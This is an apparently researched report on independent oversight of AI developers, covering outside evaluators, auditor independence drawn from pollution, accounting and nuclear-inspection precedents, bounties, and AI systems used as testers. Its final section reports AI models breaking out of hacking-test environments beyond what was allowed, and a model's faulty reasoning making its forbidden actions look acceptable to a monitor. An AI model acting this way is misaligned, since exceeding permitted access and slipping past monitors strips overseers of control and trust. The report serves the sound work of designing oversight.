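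Pilots show that giving outside testers access is feasible. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure.

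Neither pilot compared embedded evaluators with remote ones, so they don't show how much embedding helped. The vulnerabilities found in March are good evidence that a single outsider can notice problems a well-funded company has missed.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments of how developers monitor their internal agents, how they limit what those agents may do, and whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact secrets. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board.

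This would need many skilled people. If each of the three areas at each developer needed a permanent team as large as the one that reviewed Anthropic's research speed (about two and a half full-time staff), five developers would need about 38 full-time evaluators. The proposal also suggests vetting assessors and restricting where they may work afterwards, which would further limit who could do the work. Under an order like that of June 2026, a foreign assessor in San Francisco would need an export licence, just as Anthropic's foreign employees did.

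Supporters point to industries where inspectors already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. The analogy is imperfect because those inspectors work for a government that can close the plant. Anthropic and OpenAI promised access voluntarily, and an assessor who upsets them has no legal right to stay.

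### The Gujarat trial

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how to remove this conflict of interest comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes together:

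- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

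The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. More accurate reports therefore changed the companies' behaviour, an effect that few studies of AI testing have been able to show.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and these auditors reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more trustworthy people. This matters for AI oversight because governments and companies put much of their effort into selecting testers, and often let the company under review choose and pay them.

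The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved little. A fee that covered careful work may also have helped, since some auditors under the old system probably charged too little to take real readings.

Simply adding inspections did much less. In another experiment with the same regulator, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues doubled government inspections at some plants and had the regulator choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's ordinary inspections were much better at finding extreme polluters than the random ones, because officials used their own knowledge to choose where to go. An AI testing body could likewise assign auditors at random to remove a conflict of interest, but it should let them decide where to look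 for flaws.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat system comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A US federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and decide which firm audits which developer. Fees from AI companies that opt in would pay for the system and help new auditors enter the market.

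UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre test AI models, and no developer pays them. The memo therefore overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own tests or on contractors they choose, but it describes much of the private market accurately. If a clearinghouse assigned contractors their work, a contractor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the developer it had just audited.

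The Gujarat trial supports assigning auditors and paying them centrally, provided that someone also repeats part of the work. For AI, a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests without knowing the original results. This would be fairly easy for a simulated hacking task but much harder for a panel's judgement about a biological weapon, because experts can honestly disagree.

Voluntary membership is a serious weakness because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to join, whereas the audits of Gujarat's plants were mandatory. Illinois's annual audits, due to begin in 2028, would be a more natural place to try random assignment because the state's large developers can't decline them.

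Random assignment also requires enough competent firms. If only four can test a model for biological risks, and three of them already work for the developer, the clearinghouse has only one firm to choose from. Accreditation could make this worse by setting standards that only established firms can meet.

A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists favors having private auditors do the testing partly because it worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But an administration that reportedly halted CAISI's model reports in June could try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits.

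An example from financial regulation suggests that such proposals would be difficult to adopt. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider a system for assigning credit-rating agencies to certain investments, so that banks could no longer shop for a good rating. The commission studied the idea but never adopted it.

### Audit levels and an auditor of auditors

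Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access to private information and examine the company more broadly. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at level 3 or 4.

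Grading audits would prevent a developer from presenting a quick test done through an ordinary user account as a thorough review. Grading alone wouldn't admit new testers. A high level might even reduce the number of eligible auditors, because the proposal also calls for deep expertise and a waiting period when people move between auditing and the industry. To limit this effect, Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations work together and that accreditation include separate endorsements for specialities. A small group that knows only African languages or only virology could then contribute to a larger audit.

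The case for the levels relies on argument, but there is better evidence for another part of the proposal, a body that inspects the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to check the work of accounting firms.

Some foreign governments have refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, and China did so until 2022. Lamoreaux's 2016 study, *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used these refusals to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups' audits had looked similar before the inspections began.

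Governments didn't refuse access at random, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still some of the closest evidence on what happens when a government keeps out foreign inspectors. The inspectors added a check of their own and also improved the work of local auditors, which suggests that a foreign testing institute could be useful even if it repeated only a few of an American agency's tests.

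### How states reject nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has formal rules that let countries reject individual inspectors. Under its standard agreements, the agency proposes inspectors for a country, and the government may object to any of them, then or later, without having to prove that the person is a spy. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its board.

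In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, and included experts on uranium enrichment. Diplomats said they were French and German. Iran linked the decision to political pressure from the United States, France, Germany and Britain, so it seems to have been responding to the actions of the inspectors' governments rather than to anything the inspectors had done.

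Grossi called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" and said it seriously affected the agency's work. Inspections continued with other staff, and nobody has published a measure of what the less experienced teams missed. In November 2024 Iran offered to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left in July. Some returned in August, but not to the bombed sites. This much larger loss of access makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the 2023 refusals.

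The United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq support both sides of the argument. In 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of the team looking for its banned weapons. The team's head, Richard Butler, withdrew nearly everyone else rather than let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality, and the whole team returned about a week later. But in January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. Iraq had a motive to obstruct the team because it had weapons programmes to hide, but its suspicion of American inspectors was partly justified.

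AI testing differs in who excludes the inspectors. Iran and Iraq turned inspectors away from their own facilities, while in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked private companies to keep out an ally's institute. UK AISI also has no treaty to rely on. It can't compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

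Rules like the IAEA's could still improve on current practice in AI testing. Under a similar agreement for AI, a government could reject a particular tester but would have to accept a qualified replacement, and repeated refusals would go to a joint committee. This would protect governments from individuals they distrust without allowing them to cancel the test. However, the Iranian case suggests that a government determined to prevent inspection can break such rules.

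### Recognising an ally's vetting

Under mutual recognition, the United States and Britain would accept each other's security clearances for AI testing. A cleared researcher at UK AISI could then work on a classified American test without becoming a US citizen. No detailed scheme for AI testing seems to exist, but the two countries already do something similar with military secrets. Since 1958, a defence agreement has let them exchange information on nuclear weapon design.

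The main drawback of countries accepting each other's security vetting is that each is exposed to the other's mistakes. During the Second World War, the United States accepted British assurances about the scientists Britain sent to work on the atomic bomb. One of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, was passing the designs to the Soviet Union. A rule against anyone born abroad would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded many of the project's leading scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe.

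Mutual recognition would not have prevented the September exclusion, because the American official's stated reason was that the United States should see new models first. It would help more against an order like the one in June, which treated a cleared British tester and a hostile foreign agent alike. Two weeks after that order, the government exempted trusted partners' foreign staff, which worked a little like recognition but relied on the employer's judgement rather than an ally's.

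It would also help only people whom an ally has cleared. A Khmer speaker in Phnom Penh or a doctor in Lagos would gain nothing, although many tests that need their knowledge involve no secrets and shouldn't require a clearance.

### Opening tests to anyone

Public bounties avoid most eligibility rules by paying anyone who finds a qualifying flaw, whatever their nationality or education. The open contests described earlier are direct evidence that people find flaws when offered such rewards, but no experiment has shown that an open group does better than an invited one on the same task.

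METR's security problems in 2026 are a small example. In May, a bug in one of its public websites made unpublished test data accessible, including data from sensitive models, which METR had put in the database by accident. The attackers who probed METR that month seem to have missed the bug, but an independent researcher found it and reported it privately, and METR paid a bounty. METR didn't need to vet this person in advance, because the website was already open to everyone.

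An open bounty contest adds little risk if the public can already use the system, but giving thousands of strangers an unreleased model without safeguards would be reckless. A developer could instead use an open contest to find skilled people, then vet the best of them for sensitive work. Even a few such recruits could be valuable, since individual participants supplied whole families of attacks in one of Gray Swan's contests.

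Cost is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its week-long public challenge, about a third of the annual salary CAISI offered a cyber specialist. That figure excludes the cost of checking submissions, which can be large when AI tools make it easy to send hundreds of plausible but worthless reports. Researchers also need legal protection, such as safe harbors, or the careful ones may stay away.

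### AI systems as testers

AI systems can do some of the work for which human evaluators are too scarce or too expensive. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the test environment before the real evaluation by having the model try to escape from it, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The model may find an open connection that a hurried engineer missed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse information too sensitive to share and give auditors only its conclusions. The auditors would have to trust that system, which is a problem if the developer built it.

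In its 2026 investigation, Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs because no team could read them all. METR and Redwood Research also delegated much of their analysis at OpenAI that year to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable".

Rare events are especially hard to find. The break-ins Anthropic first reported occurred in six of its 141,006 runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so reviewers would have to read roughly 235 flagged runs for each real case. That is far less work than reading every run, but the reviewers must still be able to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. According to Irregular, ordinary monitoring tools struggle with this because hacking tests consist largely of suspicious behaviour.

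A model's explanations can also mislead the monitor. In the Irregular incidents, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged this behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that judges actions without seeing the model's reasons might do better, but it would lose information that often reveals bad intentions.

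AI testers make a small group of people more productive, but outsiders are still needed. Anthropic's automated search missed a set of runs in which the models also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic discovered the missing runs in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review.
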